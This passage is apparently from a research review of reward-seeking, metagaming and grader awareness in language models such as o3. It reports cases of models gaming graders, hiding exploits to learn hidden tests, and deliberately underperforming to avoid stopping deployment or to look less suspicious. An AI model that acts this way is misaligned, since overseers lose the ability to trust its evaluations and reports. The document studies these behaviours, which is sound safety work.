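In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that models which learn to exploit their graders can go on to misbehave in situations unlike those in their training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to such models coming to treat the grader's approval as a different target from doing the task. That explanation also fits the effect of inoculation prompting, which tells the model that the exploit is acceptable. According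 to the paper, this method reduces the problem but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

o3 didn't follow this pattern. Researchers ran some of MacDiarmid's tests during its capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour, and they rarely observed successful reward hacking in its training environments. Its growing sensitivity to graders therefore doesn't seem to have depended on frequent successful cheating.

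### Reasoning about graders before and after safety training

A model's written reasoning is more direct evidence of how it thinks about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied what o3 wrote during the same capabilities training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story, such as asking whether hidden tests will run on some code. This is similar to how a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge that their character couldn't have.

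Metagaming increased in tests of alignment and in tests of ability. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that the scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 wasn't being trained on such evaluations. In the report-falsification scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase also depended on incentives. In one quiz, o3 reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on when the instructions said that a score above a threshold would stop its deployment, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would stop it.

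OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including alignment training, before release. The effect on metagaming varied widely:

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming before later training | In the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where a high score stops deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the falsification scenario, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether o3 had learned to act honestly for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In the quiz, deliberately poor answers and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, so the later training didn't remove the problem everywhere.

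Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures aren't comparable, because they come from different models and measure different things, and they cover only reasoning that the models wrote out. Still, they are a reason not to assume that rates from alignment scenarios, many of which put models under unusual pressure, apply to everyday conversations.

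Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In a scenario about falsifying survey answers, o3 wrote more and more about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at them in 39% to 42%. Those figures barely differ between the checkpoints, although the gap from the document method rose considerably.

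### A stray note about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related post, reports an even simpler test. A user asks for an even number, but a stray line in the prompt indicates that odd numbers are rewarded. The test raises no ethical question, and it doesn't matter whether the situation is real.

The late o3 checkpoint followed the note more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did. The model also responded to the note's meaning. As training went on, it followed notes about a "score" or "grade" more often, but it didn't produce the indicated number when the note called it a "cost" or "loss". By the end of capabilities training, it could follow a note written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

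The model still followed the note in some samples when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, which suggests that it wasn't just confused about what the user wanted. It also followed the note when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning. In one such case, it argued that the dataset was probably too big for anyone to check and that the warning was meant to scare it.

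These results are close to what we would expect from the second *Pong* player, who starts missing the ball when told that misses now score. But a model may treat an odd-looking note as part of the puzzle, which is a weakness of any test that mentions reward in the prompt. Small changes in wording greatly changed how often the model followed the note, so the consistent difference between checkpoints is more informative than any single rate.

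The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that later training reduced the behaviour. A commenter on the post who was familiar with the research said that when the released model ignored the note, it often wrote at length about being tested. Part of its better behaviour may therefore depend on recognising tests, but nobody had yet run an experiment to measure how much.

### Grader awareness in other models

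Anthropic has reported related findings in the system cards for its Claude models. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

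Anthropic also monitored Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

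The Fable 5 result is stronger than the others because it comes from an intervention, which shows that the model was using information about its grader to earn some of its reward. But Højmark and colleagues class Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as measurements of reward-seeking. A helpful programmer also thinks about which tests the code has to pass, so to identify reward-seeking, researchers would need cases where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

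METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found behaviour aimed at graders when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

Reward-seeking could explain this behaviour, but so could a learned habit of looking for hidden tests. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the model would have done if it had believed the task was scored differently.

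### Reward as an end or as a means

None of these tests can show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal. Højmark's measure counts the two motives together by design, so a large gap is equally good evidence for Mallen's reward-seekers and for his schemers.

Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about what o3's open pursuit of reward suggests. One argued that a schemer would be foolish to chase a trivial reward openly, so a model that does this probably cares about its reward in the current episode. Another thought we can't tell, because a schemer might correctly predict that getting caught in a toy test wouldn't lead to serious retraining. It might also have learned a general habit of seeking reward because this had served its other goals so well, and then apply the habit without thinking about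 those goals.

According to the second reply, o3 tended to reason at great length about the purpose of any question about reward, and its reasoning often supported several interpretations at once. This makes Mallen's honest test harder to use. The same participant doubted that o3 was pursuing a hidden long-term plan, but only because they thought it couldn't sustain one.

Apollo Research stated the main finding of its October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, in the title, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A model that seeks reward to protect its goals has to consider something like this, so the finding makes that kind of reward-seeking more conceivable. But occasionally considering the effects of training is very different from choosing actions because of them.

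### How Turner's view and the selection view fit the results

At least in these tests, the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour in new directions when it learned something new about the grader. This rules out the simple picture of language models in which reward leaves behind only fixed habits, as it did in the *CoinRun* agent, because a model with only such habits wouldn't have changed in this way.

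Turner can accept most of the results, because he denies only that reward will be an agent's main motive. The style tests don't contradict this, since even a weak preference for what the grader rewards could determine which of two kinds of quotation mark a model uses.

The promise test is harder for him to explain. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the task unfinished 91% of the time. It seems to have chosen reward over completing the task, and the rate is above his threshold of 70%. But his prediction concerns varied tasks and requires the model to try to influence the reward signal itself, which o3 didn't do here. The model might also have kept its promise because it values honesty and the documents reminded it of that. The comparison with the other set of documents makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because those documents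 discussed honesty just as much.

The trend during training casts more doubt on Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward optimisers spontaneously. If o3's capabilities training increased its sensitivity to graders, further training of the same kind might increase it more. Turner could reply that the training only amplified ideas that o3 had already absorbed from text about AI. The document method can't settle this, because it works only on models that can read about graders.

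People who expect training to select for reward-seeking predicted this trend, and o3's results are the best evidence for it so far. But they come from a single training run, and Højmark's team had no version of o3 with less varied training for comparison, so the experiments don't test whether variety was the cause. In Redwood's models, training on a narrow set of coding tasks with exploitable tests was enough to produce a large increase, at least on other coding tasks.

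The selection view also allows that later training could remove the late checkpoint's behaviour. Mallen expects the outcome to depend on what a model's whole training rewards, including any safety training. Testing the released o3 with the same documents would show how much of its sensitivity to graders remained, and would be more relevant to the models people use than any result from the earlier checkpoints.
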